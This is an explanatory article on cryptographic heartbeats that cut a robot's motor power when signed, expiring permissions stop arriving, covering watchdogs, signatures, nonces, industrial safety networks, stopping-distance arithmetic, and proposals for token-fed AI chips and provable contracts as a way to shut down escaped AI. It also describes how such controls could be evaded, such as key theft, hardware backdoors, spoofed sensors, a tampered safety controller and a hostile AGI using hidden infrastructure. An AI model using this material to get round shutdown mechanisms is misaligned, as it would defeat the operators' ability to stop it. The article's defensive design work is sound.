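# Cryptographic heartbeats that stop a robot's actuators when a safety check is no longer confirmed

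## What a cryptographic heartbeat is and what it has to do

A cryptographic heartbeat is a stream of short-lived, authenticated permissions that a machine needs to keep moving. A robot's motors have power only while fresh permissions arrive, and a protected component sends them only while it can confirm a stated condition, for instance that nobody is within the arm's reach. Trams and trains have had simpler versions, without cryptography, for about a century. The cryptography guards against a newer threat, an intruder who controls the robot's own software and uses it to report falsely that the condition is met.

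In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that engineers have traditionally separated safety, which concerns random faults, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. In a robot, a fault or an attack can cause the same collision. They argue for hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands while the robot is running.

### One cycle of a robot arm

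The arm described here is a composite, since no published robot appears to combine all of its parts, and its timings are only illustrative. It has a safety constraint, meaning a condition that must hold for motion to continue: the tool moves at less than 250 mm per second and the marked zone around the arm is empty. (The speed is the limit that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives for an arm while a worker is teaching it a task.)

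Each cycle begins when the gate, a small circuit in the electronics that feed current to the motor (the motor drive), sends a fresh random number to the trusted module, a protected component that the rest of the robot cannot alter. The trusted module reads the speed and zone sensors. If the constraint holds, it signs a ticket containing the random number and a duration, here 100 milliseconds. The robot's ordinary computer can carry the ticket to the gate, and could lose or delay it, but cannot forge one. If the signature and number are valid, the gate restarts a 100-millisecond countdown and draws a new number for the next cycle.

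When a worker steps into the zone, the trusted module stops signing tickets. The countdown then reaches zero, which is called a lapse, and the gate triggers safe torque off, a drive function that removes the power that can turn the motor. A lapse requires no stop command, so the motor also loses power if the trusted module crashes, a cable breaks or a hostile program on the computer discards the tickets.

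### Dead man's switches and watchdog timers

The dead man's switch is an earlier, mechanical version of this arrangement, a handle or pedal that a driver must hold to keep the vehicle going. Industrial robots have a similar switch, which OSHA lists as an enabling device that "permits motion when continuously activated". The US robot standard requires a three-position type, which lets the robot move only while the worker holds the middle position and stops it if the worker lets go or squeezes hard.

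A signal that never changes is easy to produce by accident. In 2003, a train driver died of a heart attack at the controls near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the weight of the driver's body kept the pedal down. Many railways therefore add a vigilance device, which periodically sounds a signal and applies the brakes unless the driver responds by moving a control. The random number in the arm's ticket serves a similar purpose, because an old answer does not match a new prompt.

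Computers have their own version, the watchdog timer. *The Grenade Timer* (Stajano and Anderson, 2000) describes it as a counter that falls by one at every clock tick and resets the processor at zero. Working software reloads the counter regularly, so the processor resets if the software hangs. Engineers developed the device for industrial process control, where electrical noise could flip bits in memory and leave a processor executing nonsense. A watchdog can also monitor a heartbeat, a message repeated at set intervals, and trigger a stop or reset when the message is absent. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) points out that the watchdog can itself fail, either through a design fault in its algorithm or because the computer it runs on loses its network connection.

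Ordinary watchdogs are designed to catch broken software, but a program under an intruder's control can keep running and reload the counter for as long as the intruder likes. Xu, Huber and colleagues, in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, trace this weakness to the fact that software restarts the watchdog without authentication. The restart is often just a fixed value written to a register, which shows that some program is running but doesn't identify it.

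Stajano and Anderson's solution was a counter that nobody can reload once it has started. It needs no keys, but it would stop a robot arm at the end of every period, even when the situation was safe. The arm's gate, like the authenticated watchdog timer that Xu and colleagues built, lets only a key holder postpone the stop.

### Checksums, keys and protected hardware

A checksum is a short number that the sender computes from a message using a public rule. Suppose the rule is to add up the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. The message 4 7 2 adds up to 13, so its checksum is 3. If noise turns the 7 into a 1, the receiver computes 7 instead of 3 and discards the message. But a forger who wants to send 9 9 9 can do the same addition and attach a 7, and the receiver will accept the message. Real checksums, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC) common in industrial networks, catch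 far more accidental errors, but a forger can compute them too because their rules are also public.

Stajano and Anderson express the parallel with timers as "watchdog : grenade = CRC : hash". A cryptographic hash is a function for which nobody can feasibly construct a message that yields a chosen result. To protect a ticket, the calculation must also include a secret, because otherwise a forger could replace the message and compute a new hash to match.

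In a message authentication code (MAC), that secret is a key *K* that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*) for the message *m*, and the receiver repeats the computation and checks that the tags match. Without *K*, a forger cannot produce the right tag for a new message. The method is fast enough for small controllers, but the same key both makes and checks tags, so an intruder who extracts it from the gate can issue tickets.

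A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The issuer, the party or device that signs the permissions, keeps the private key. The gate needs only the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Signatures take more computation, but the gate holds no secret key that an attacker could steal. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they run their timer inside a shared processor, because the timer holds no secrets that an attack could leak from the chip.

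The random number in the arm's cycle, called a nonce, stops someone from recording a genuine ticket and delivering it again an hour later, which neither a MAC nor a signature prevents. The gate accepts a ticket only if it contains the current nonce.

Attestation, by contrast, is meant to establish what software a device is running. Start-up code computes a hash of the program it is about to load, and the device signs that hash together with a nonce from whoever is asking. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) describes a lightweight version for cheap controllers. The chip derives a key from its own secret and the program's hash, so any change to the program produces a different key that outsiders cannot predict. Basic attestation covers only what the device loaded at start-up, so an intruder can still compromise a program after it passes.

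Two kinds of hardware commonly hold these functions. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised security chip, or an equivalent function in firmware, that stores keys, records which software started and signs statements about it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of the main processor whose code and data the operating system cannot change. In the type Huber and colleagues use, start-up code assigns each block of memory and each peripheral to a trusted or a normal side, and programs on the normal side cannot access the trusted side's memory or peripherals. They assume that an attacker cannot alter the trusted side but may be able to read secrets from it, which is another reason for a robot's gate to hold only a public key.

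### Stop commands and expiring permissions

An operator's stop command works only if it reaches the robot and something on the robot obeys it. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can interfere with both, by blocking traffic between a device and its server and by running code on the device that does not carry out commands. If the robot instead needs a regularly renewed permission to keep moving, blocking the traffic causes it to stop when the permission expires.

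In distributed computing, such a permission is called a lease. *Bodega* (2025), a paper on replicated data storage, defines it as a time-limited promise from one machine, the grantor, to another, the grantee. The grantor can end the lease early by sending a revocation message or, if the grantee does not respond, stop renewing the lease and wait for it to expire. The two clocks must run at nearly the same rate but need not show the same time. If a lease lasts *t* and the clocks drift apart by at most *d* in that time, the grantee treats the lease as over after *t* − *d*, and the grantor waits *t* + *d* before assuming it has ended. With a 100-millisecond ticket and a drift of 1 millisecond, the gate would cut torque at 99 milliseconds, and the issuer could rely on torque being off after 101. A robot can use both revocation, which is quick, and expiry, which works even when the revocation message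 does not get through.

The life of a ticket also determines how far the arm travels after the constraint has failed. At 250 mm per second, the arm moves 25 mm in 100 milliseconds, plus its stopping distance. It can travel farther if a ticket arrives late. Suppose the trusted module checks the zone just after the gate draws its nonce, the worker steps in a moment later, and the ticket arrives just before the previous countdown ends. The gate then allows another full 100 milliseconds of motion, so the arm moves for almost 200 milliseconds after the check, or almost 50 mm, before it begins to stop. The designer can prevent this extra travel by having the gate count each ticket's life from when it drew the nonce instead of from when the ticket arrived.

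How long a ticket should stay valid depends on speed and distance, which change constantly. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) converts spatial safety conditions into time budgets before the machine runs, so the controller can look up its remaining time instead of simulating the machine's motion. In a vehicle-braking benchmark, this reduced the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of 60.5 compared with an existing method that also accounts for delay. The budgets apply to late control updates and don't involve signatures, but a similar budget could set a ticket's maximum lifetime.

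Because tickets expire, anyone able to jam the link can stop the robot. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Symantec that under one percent of network-layer flooding attacks in the third quarter of 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. A ticket valid for a day would outlast nearly all of those attacks, but one valid for 100 milliseconds would outlast none, which is a reason to keep the ticket issuer on the robot, connected by a short wire.

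### What a stop does to the motor

The standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Glossary* for one of its arms defines category 0 as the immediate removal of power. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In category 1, the arm keeps its power while it brakes along the path and loses power once it has stopped. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards and the safety system monitors that the arm holds its position. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* describes the categories for a bare motor, which coasts down or is stopped by a mechanical brake in category 0 and slows along a set ramp in categories 1 and 2.

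Safe torque off produces a category 0 stop. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, it does so without using external power contactors (heavy switches in the supply line) or interrupting the supply voltage, which saves money and shortens the response. *Definitions* also cautions that the function is meant to help prevent an unintended start and does not itself stop a motor. The drive coasts if no outside force acts on it, but gravity can pull down a raised arm that has no brake.

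SEW-Eurodrive's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches category 1 with the drive function safe stop 1. One variant of this function removes torque after a fixed time, whether or not the motor has slowed. It suits a heartbeat because the final cut does not depend on software that may have caused the lapse. Category 2 is harder to justify after a suspected intrusion because the arm still has power to move, and the monitoring function is the only safeguard against unwanted movement.

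### Four questions for any design

A ticket may be based on the position of a worker's hand, an attestation of the software, a working network link or a measurement of the work area, and each gives a different assurance. An attested program can still drive an arm into an occupied zone, and a false sensor reading can carry a valid signature. Feng and colleagues, for example, cite attacks that impair a robot's obstacle detection by spoofing its laser sensors.

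The ticket issuer can be inside the robot, in the factory's control cabinet, or on a manufacturer's server in another country. Whoever holds the signing key can keep the robot moving when it should stop, and can also stop it by withholding tickets. If the design uses a message authentication code (MAC), every device that verifies tickets also holds the key.

Every component between the verifier and the motor needs to be protected as strictly as the key, and the path between them should be short. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration on a mobile transport robot that can carry up to 250 kg. Its laser scanners fed a safety controller, which cut motor power when an obstacle came too close. Weak access control let researchers alter the controller's program so that the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them.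 The same kind of change could disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the fault. A signed ticket would have made no difference if the altered controller had been the part that acted on it. A gate can act directly on the drive's safe torque off, or it can use a stop input on the robot's controller. According to *Safety manual for robot*, such an input on ABB's controllers can trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop. A stop input is easier to fit to an existing robot, but the stop then also depends on the controller being sound.

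The designer has to choose a safe state for the machine to enter when the heartbeat lapses. Resetting the processor, as an ordinary watchdog does, doesn't guarantee that a motor stops, and Huber and colleagues assume that an attacker's code can survive a reset. Cutting the power isn't always safe either, because some robots fall over without it. In laser surgery on the windpipe, the ventilator pauses while the laser fires, so a lapse has to switch the laser off and the ventilator back on.

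## The AI safety proposal: machines that need a steady supply of signed tokens

In AI safety, the idea of a machine that runs only while it keeps receiving signed permissions began with computer chips. In June 2022 the physicist Anthony Aguirre posted *Crypto-fed Computation* on the online forum LessWrong. He proposed building a lock into graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, so that they would need a continuing stream of cryptographic keys. Without new keys, a chip would slow to a fraction of its normal speed or stop.

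Whoever supplied the keys could see how much computation each project used, and could end a project by no longer sending it keys. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would run out of keys unless it also captured their source.

### Three ways to feed a chip

Aguirre sketched three designs and warned that cryptographic engineering was not the author's field. In the "coin-fed" design, the chip controls a wallet of digital tokens on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. To perform *N* computations, the chip must destroy *M* tokens by sending them to an address that nobody can use. The controller keeps the chip running by adding tokens to the wallet. Aguirre was unsure how the chip could confirm that the tokens had been destroyed, since an intruder might intercept the transaction and return a false confirmation.

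The design closest to the robot arm's tickets uses signed messages. The chip and a separate hardware controller each hold a private key that exists nowhere else, and they exchange public keys during setup. The chip signs a request for *N* more computations, and the controller signs a permission or refuses. One controller could serve many chips. The weak point is the communication software on the chip, which would have to be provably secure against tampering.

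The remaining design needs very little software. The manufacturer chooses a text *s* and secret random numbers *k*₁, *k*₂, …, then uses the standard hash function SHA-256 to compute a hash *h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*s*, *k*ᵢ) for each number. The chip stores the text and the hashes, while the controller keeps the secret numbers. When the chip receives a number, it hashes that number with *s* and looks for a match. If it finds one, it unlocks the amount of computation assigned to that entry, then erases the entry so that the number cannot work twice. Someone who reads the hashes out of the chip cannot feasibly recover the numbers, but the supply of numbers is finite, which limits how much the chip can ever compute.

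In all three designs, a key authorizes a certain amount of computation rather than a period of time. Aguirre noticed that a chip could request more keys than it needed and save the surplus. If it had saved a day's worth, the off-switch would take a day to work. The arm's gate prevents this with its nonce, because nobody can collect a ticket for a number the gate hasn't drawn yet.

A chip is also easier to put into a safe state than a robot that falls over without power. Aguirre suggested letting a chip run slowly when it stops receiving tokens, so that its programs would continue without disruption but achieve little.

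### The scheme in *Provably safe systems*

A year later, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the idea part of a much larger plan to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. They proposed requiring proof of safety before machines act.

The process starts with a formal specification, a statement in mathematical logic of what a device may do. To use the device, a program must supply evidence that it complies, which might be a cryptographic signature or a proof attached to the program (proof-carrying code). Secure hardware checks the evidence before the action and blocks the action if the check fails. Tegmark and Omohundro call this combination of hardware and rules a "provable contract". Further rules, which they call meta-contracts, govern changes to the contract,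 for instance by requiring a vote. If someone tampers with the hardware, it erases its keys.

One application they list is a GPU that needs a steady supply of tokens, or "crypto drip", an idea they credit to Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to a project it had approved as safe, and the project would distribute them across its hardware. They add that the tokens could expire after a short time, so the issuer could shut down every AI system that depended on them by halting the supply. Expiry closes the gap that saved keys left in Aguirre's designs, provided nobody steals the issuer's key.

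Distributing tokens through a project can delay a shutdown by the regulator. Suppose the regulator's allowance lasts a day, and the project's server uses it to issue tokens that each last a second. The project can then stop a machine within about a second, but the regulator may have to wait a day unless it can also revoke the allowance.

The crypto drip and the expiring tokens concern chips only. Tegmark and Omohundro mention robots and drones when they discuss provable contracts, which could, for example, prevent a drone from flying without a proof of safety. Neither they nor Aguirre describe a robot whose motors need a steady supply of tokens. A cryptographic heartbeat for a robot combines the two ideas, taking the expiring token from the chip proposal and the check before a physical action from the provable contract. The combination matters because cutting off tokens to the chips in a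 data centre would end their commands to a robot, but the robot's own electronics would determine what its motors did next.

### Why a proof might hold against a cleverer opponent

Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof is that no AI, however capable, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. Testing, by contrast, can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain.

Their plan also relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so the search can be enormous. Checking is quick, and Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI find the proof and trust only the specification and the checker. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) also argues that it doesn't matter if language models write nonsense proofs, because the checker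 rejects them and the models have to try again.

Breaking a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. If finding a proof of length *n* takes about 2ⁿ attempts, finding one of length 2*n* takes about 2²ⁿ, but finding two separate proofs of length *n* takes only about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of about a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to find ways to divide proofs, much as programmers split a large program into small functions.

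Tegmark and Omohundro even argue that safety requires proof. Gödel's completeness theorem establishes that if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they infer that a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

This inference is too strong for a physical machine. If the axioms don't imply the property, some possible system fits the axioms but lacks the property, though the machine in the factory may still have it. For example, a description of the arm's gate that omits the supply voltage may not be enough to prove that the gate works, even if the real voltage never leaves the safe range. The reverse problem is more serious, because a proof covers only machines that fit the description, and an adversary can try to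 push the real machine outside it.

### From the model to the machine

Turning a safety constraint into logic can be easy or hopeless, depending on the constraint. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the software engineer Andrew Dickson (2024) considers a hard case from the provable-safety literature, a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot produce anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, deliberately minimal cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on the essay objected that the proposals are for something narrower, such as a machine that cannot make certain listed pathogens.

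Robots allow a similar narrowing. Nobody knows how to formalise "the arm never hurts anyone", but a designer can write a precise rule that if the motor's enable signal is on at time *t*, the gate has accepted a correctly signed ticket for a nonce it drew no more than 100 milliseconds before *t*. Proving this rule still requires assuming that nobody can forge a signature, which rests on the presumed difficulty of certain mathematical problems. The rule also doesn't cover the worker's safety, so someone has to establish separately that 100 milliseconds is short enough and that the zone sensors cover every way in.

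Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked for bugs in the code, but not for a short circuit, a faulty transistor or anything else that could spoil the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect code would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to 40 percent. Dickson adds that no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

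Omohundro, replying to Dickson, agreed with most of these points and accepted that the rare use of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult. But Omohundro thought engineers could design new systems with verification in mind, which is much easier than verifying existing ones. Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. That theory holds at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10. Others in the discussion answered that nobody can compute the behaviour of ordinary objects from it, so engineers use separate approximations for friction, fluids and semiconductors. Models of a robot's gearbox and brakes rely on such approximations.

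Omohundro's better reply was that one can prove facts about a motion without simulating it. A mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* obeys *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*, where *x* is its displacement from its rest position. From this equation one can prove that the total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² never changes, so the speed *v* never exceeds √(2*E*/*m*). With a mass of 2 kg and an energy of 1 joule, the limit is 1 metre per second, however long the motion lasts. Similar reasoning could give a limit on how far a robot arm travels after its motor loses torque. The limit fails if something the equation omits adds energy, such as a heavy load pulling the arm down.

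Even a good model must match the actual machine. Dickson concludes that guaranteeing to a buyer that every wire and transistor matches the proof, and that the chip contains no hidden backdoor, would require intensive and continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite an attack in which someone adds a tiny component to a chip during manufacture, and a rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a backdoor. They propose protected factories, records of where each chip has been, and designs that make inspection easier.

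They also want tamper sensors that trigger the erasure of keys, or even blow a fuse that disables the hardware. They acknowledge that attackers could set off these defences to disable a machine. For a robot, this could be worse than an ordinary lapse, because the owner would have to install new keys or parts before it could move again.

The contract also depends on trustworthy sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro note that an intruder might alter the video from a single camera, so they propose checking several sensors against one another. They list provably valid sensors among the unsolved research problems.

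Other critics doubt the larger ambition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. That is a remote concern for a switch that cuts power to a motor. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, welcomes formally verified tools but denies that they can replace work on AI safety. Omohundro's stated aim was more modest than that criticism implies. He wanted to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, not to prove that an AI will behave well. When another commenter suggested that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge". A heartbeat has the same limit, since it stops only the machines fitted with one.

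### The forecast that proofs would become cheap

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro suspected that automated theorem proving was on the verge of a revolution, as several other fields of AI had been around 2014. Verified systems such as seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken "gargantuan effort" to produce. Omohundro told Dickson in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026.

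AI has more than met that forecast. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which mathematicians had been working together to formalise since 2024. The company's AI model, Claude, wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a result closer to what a robot needs. In a collaboration with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

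The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude turned each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, and proved it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply to 239 specified entry points into the libraries. The guarantees assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a family of processor designs.

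For most of the libraries, then, the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors. This is valuable because intruders often use memory errors to take over a program. But a ticket checker that accepted every ticket, even forged ones, could also be proven never to crash. A gate needs a proof that it accepts only the right tickets, and does so before its deadline. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude produced one proof of this more demanding kind, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, conforms to a published specification. A gate's rules could be much shorter than that specification, so a gate is a promising candidate for a similar proof.

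Verification is also spreading to other processors. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a processor family far more common than RISC-V. The proof concerns the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

Writing the right specification remains difficult. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with modelling and specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, find in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has indeed moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made verification mainstream, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "verified" to mean very different things. For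 the arm, easier proofs make a trustworthy gate easier to build, but the zone, the sensors and the stopping distance still need measurement and testing.

### Expiring licences for AI chips

Aguirre expected chipmakers and their customers to resist the lock. It would add complexity and probably cost, and it would give outsiders control. Anyone who disliked it could buy chips without it. Aguirre suggested that governments might require the lock as a condition of subsidies or as part of export controls.

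In a similar idea that policy researchers now call offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. A published design for a minimal version would need only a firmware update on chips that can already verify their firmware, block reinstallation of older versions that lack the licence check, and provide secure permanent memory for recording used licences. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, appears from public documentation to have all three features. Someone with physical access could still attack the hardware.

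In 2025 this was still a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses offline licensing as a future option, alongside chips that report their location to help enforce export controls. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out technical options for a more general approach, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". The British research agency ARIA commissioned this work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how countries could use chips with these guarantees to limit the spread of dangerous AI and manage the risks of military systems.

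The chip licences in a US rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, by contrast, are legal permits to export a chip, so revoking one would not switch off a chip that had already arrived. According to the law firm Finnegan, the rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain AI chips below set performance thresholds.

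## Factory safety networks: heartbeats that already stop motors, mostly without keys

Many production lines already use heartbeats to stop motors, while expiring licences for AI chips remain a proposal. A safety controller sends each motor drive a new message every few milliseconds. If the messages stop, a watchdog timer in the drive expires and the machine enters its safe state. Unlike the robot arm's tickets, almost none of these heartbeats uses a key. Engineers designed them to withstand electrical noise, broken cables and failing switches rather than deliberate attacks.

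Two common versions are PROFIsafe, which runs over PROFINET industrial networks, and Safety over EtherCAT (FSoE), which usually runs over EtherCAT networks. According to the EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019), certified FSoE products have been available since 2005, and 41 vendors supported the protocol by the end of 2019.

### Safety messages on an untrusted network

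Both protocols send safety messages over the same cables as ordinary traffic, which saves wiring. They treat the network as a "black channel". IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2010), the standard for FSoE, defines this as a channel "without available evidence of design or validation" under the general standard for functional safety. Anything between the two ends may lose, delay or garble a message, so the devices at each end have to detect this. An FSoE device typically has two processors that both run the safety protocol, but the switches and gateways between devices can be ordinary, and part of the route can be wireless.

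A light curtain guarding a robot is a row of beams across an opening. Its message might contain a 1 while the beams are clear and a 0 when something interrupts them. In PROFIsafe, a status byte and a checksum of three or four bytes follow this data. The message's sequence number and address aren't sent over the network. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution* explains that each end keeps its own counter and includes both the counter and the address when computing the checksum. If the two ends disagree about either one, the checksums don't match. The association calls the checksum a "signature", but it involves no secret key.

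PROFIsafe uses a 24-bit counter to tell new messages from old ones, because some switches store messages and can release them late. Without such switches, a single alternating bit would almost have been enough. At 100 messages a second, the counter takes almost two days to repeat. It protects against accidental repetition, much as the nonce in the arm's ticket protects against deliberate replay.

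The international standard for safety networks lists the faults that a protocol must handle. The OPC Foundation's *Safety measures* matches these faults to four kinds of defence in a related protocol, OPC UA Safety. PROFIsafe and FSoE use the same four kinds.

| Fault | Sequence number | Watchdog | Address or ID | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | | | | Yes |
| Repeated message | Yes | Yes | | |
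| Messages in the wrong order | Yes | | | |
| Lost message | Yes | Yes | | |
| Late message | | Yes | | |
| Inserted message | Yes | | | |
| Ordinary message mistaken for a safety message | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Message delivered to the wrong device | | | Yes | |

Only the watchdog detects a message that is correct except for being late. The standard calls the mistaken message a "masquerade", though the term refers to an accident rather than deliberate impersonation.

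Engineers chose the checksums to meet a numerical limit on dangerous failures. At safety integrity level 3, a demanding grade that both protocols support, a complete safety function may fail dangerously at most once in 10⁷ hours. The network may contribute at most one percent of that rate, or one failure in 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years). Both protocols meet this limit even if one bit in a hundred arrives wrong.

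### What the receiver does after a lapse

A PROFIsafe device restarts its watchdog only when a valid message with the next number arrives. If the watchdog expires, the device has to start its safety reaction by itself, for instance by stopping a movement. After a communication error, the protocol replaces the real data with fail-safe values, normally all zeros, which remove power. The light curtain also sends 0 for "interrupted", so a communication error has the same effect as an interrupted beam. For a machine that is safer at low speed than without power, a separate flag activates a different safe state.

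The machine usually can't restart by itself when the messages return. The safety controller first requires an operator's acknowledgement, and the device can light a lamp to show that one is needed.

In FSoE, the heartbeat is a two-way exchange. The master, usually the safety controller, sends a message and starts a watchdog timer. The slave, for example a drive, replies, and the master can send the next message only after receiving a valid reply. The slave runs its own watchdog to monitor the master. If either watchdog expires, the connection returns to a reset state and the outputs stay safe until the two devices have identified each other again and exchanged their settings.

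The master starts its countdown when it sends a message, so the countdown covers the whole round trip. If the slave takes a reading after receiving that message, the reading can't be older than the watchdog time when the master accepts it. The arm's gate gets the same benefit if it counts a ticket's life from when it drew the nonce.

### How far the machine travels

Suppose the messages stop while a machine is moving at speed *v*. It continues at full speed until the watchdog lapses and the drive reacts, then it brakes. With a constant deceleration *a*, it travels about

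*d* = *v*(*t*_watchdog + *t*_drive) + *v*²/(2*a*).

A machine moving at 1 metre per second, with a 30-millisecond watchdog, a 10-millisecond drive reaction and a deceleration of 5 m/s², travels 0.04 m before braking and 0.10 m while braking, or 0.14 m in total. The countdown in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is measured in seconds, so it would be much too coarse to serve as this watchdog.

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 2 metres per second, the total stopping distance is 0.48 m, and a faster watchdog would hardly shorten it because braking accounts for 0.40 m. At 250 mm per second, the speed limit for teaching a robot, the total is only 16 mm, and the robot covers more than half of that before braking starts. Deceleration depends on the type of stop. If the drive simply removes torque and friction slows the machine at 1 m/s², the stopping distance at 1 metre per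 second rises to 0.54 m.

The formula starts from the last accepted message and covers only one connection. A light curtain often reports to a safety controller, which then sends its own messages to the drive. With a second 30-millisecond watchdog on that route, the machine could travel another 30 mm, plus the distance it covers while the controller computes. A safety engineer has to add up the worst-case delays along the whole chain before deciding how far from the machine to place the light curtain.

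### How often it stops for nothing

A shorter watchdog timeout reduces the stopping distance but allows fewer lost messages before the drive stops. Suppose a drive receives *n* messages a second, the network loses each one with probability *p*, and the drive stops after *k* losses in a row. If the losses are independent, the drive stops unnecessarily about *n* × *p*ᵏ times per second.

At 100 messages a second, one is due every 10 milliseconds, so a 30-millisecond watchdog trips after three losses in a row. If one message in 1,000 is lost, this happens at a rate of 100 × 10⁻⁹ per second, or once every ten million seconds. A machine that runs all year would stop unnecessarily about three times.

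Real losses often come in bursts, for example when a welding machine starts up nearby or a robot bends a worn cable. Let *q* be the probability that the message after a lost one is also lost. Then a fraction 1 − *q* of losses start a new burst, and a burst lasts at least *k* messages with probability *q*ᵏ⁻¹, so bursts that long occur at a rate of *n* × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *q*ᵏ⁻¹. In the table, the average loss stays at one in 1,000 and only the clustering changes.

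| Losses before a stop | Watchdog | Travel at 1 m/s | Independent losses | Bursts, *q* = 0.1 | Bursts, *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 ms | 0.13 m | 9 stops a day | One every 2 minutes | One every 40 seconds |
| 3 | 30 ms | 0.14 m | 3 stops a year | One every 19 minutes | One every 80 seconds |
| 4 | 40 ms | 0.15 m | One in about 300 years | One every 3 hours | One every 160 seconds |

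If message losses are independent, waiting for one more message before stopping adds 10 mm of travel and makes unwanted stops a thousand times rarer. If half of all losses are followed by another, the same 10 mm only halves the number of unwanted stops. An engineer setting a watchdog therefore needs to know how long bursts of losses last, because the average loss rate is a poor guide. In the worst column, repairing the cable would help more than any change to the watchdog setting.

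Unwanted stops also become more frequent as the number of connections grows. A plant with 200 drives, each making three unwanted stops a year, would have one or two every day. A person usually has to acknowledge each stop, and the stop may spoil the part in the machine. If a restart takes five minutes, the nine stops a day in the first row add up to about 43 minutes of lost production.

Corrupted messages can be more disruptive than lost ones. The EtherCAT Technology Group lists a failed checksum as a cause of an immediate reset. Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety* instead describes a watchdog that runs out after several checksum errors in a row. If a single error stops the motors, one corrupted message in a million would cause about nine stops a day at 100 messages a second. Ordinary Ethernet equipment discards most damaged messages before they reach the safety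 software, so most corruption appears there as missing messages.

The failure target of one in 10⁹ hours does not measure any of this. If one bit in a hundred were wrong, the shortest FSoE message, at 48 bits, would arrive intact only about 62 percent of the time, and the machine would be safe but would hardly ever run.

### Forged safety messages

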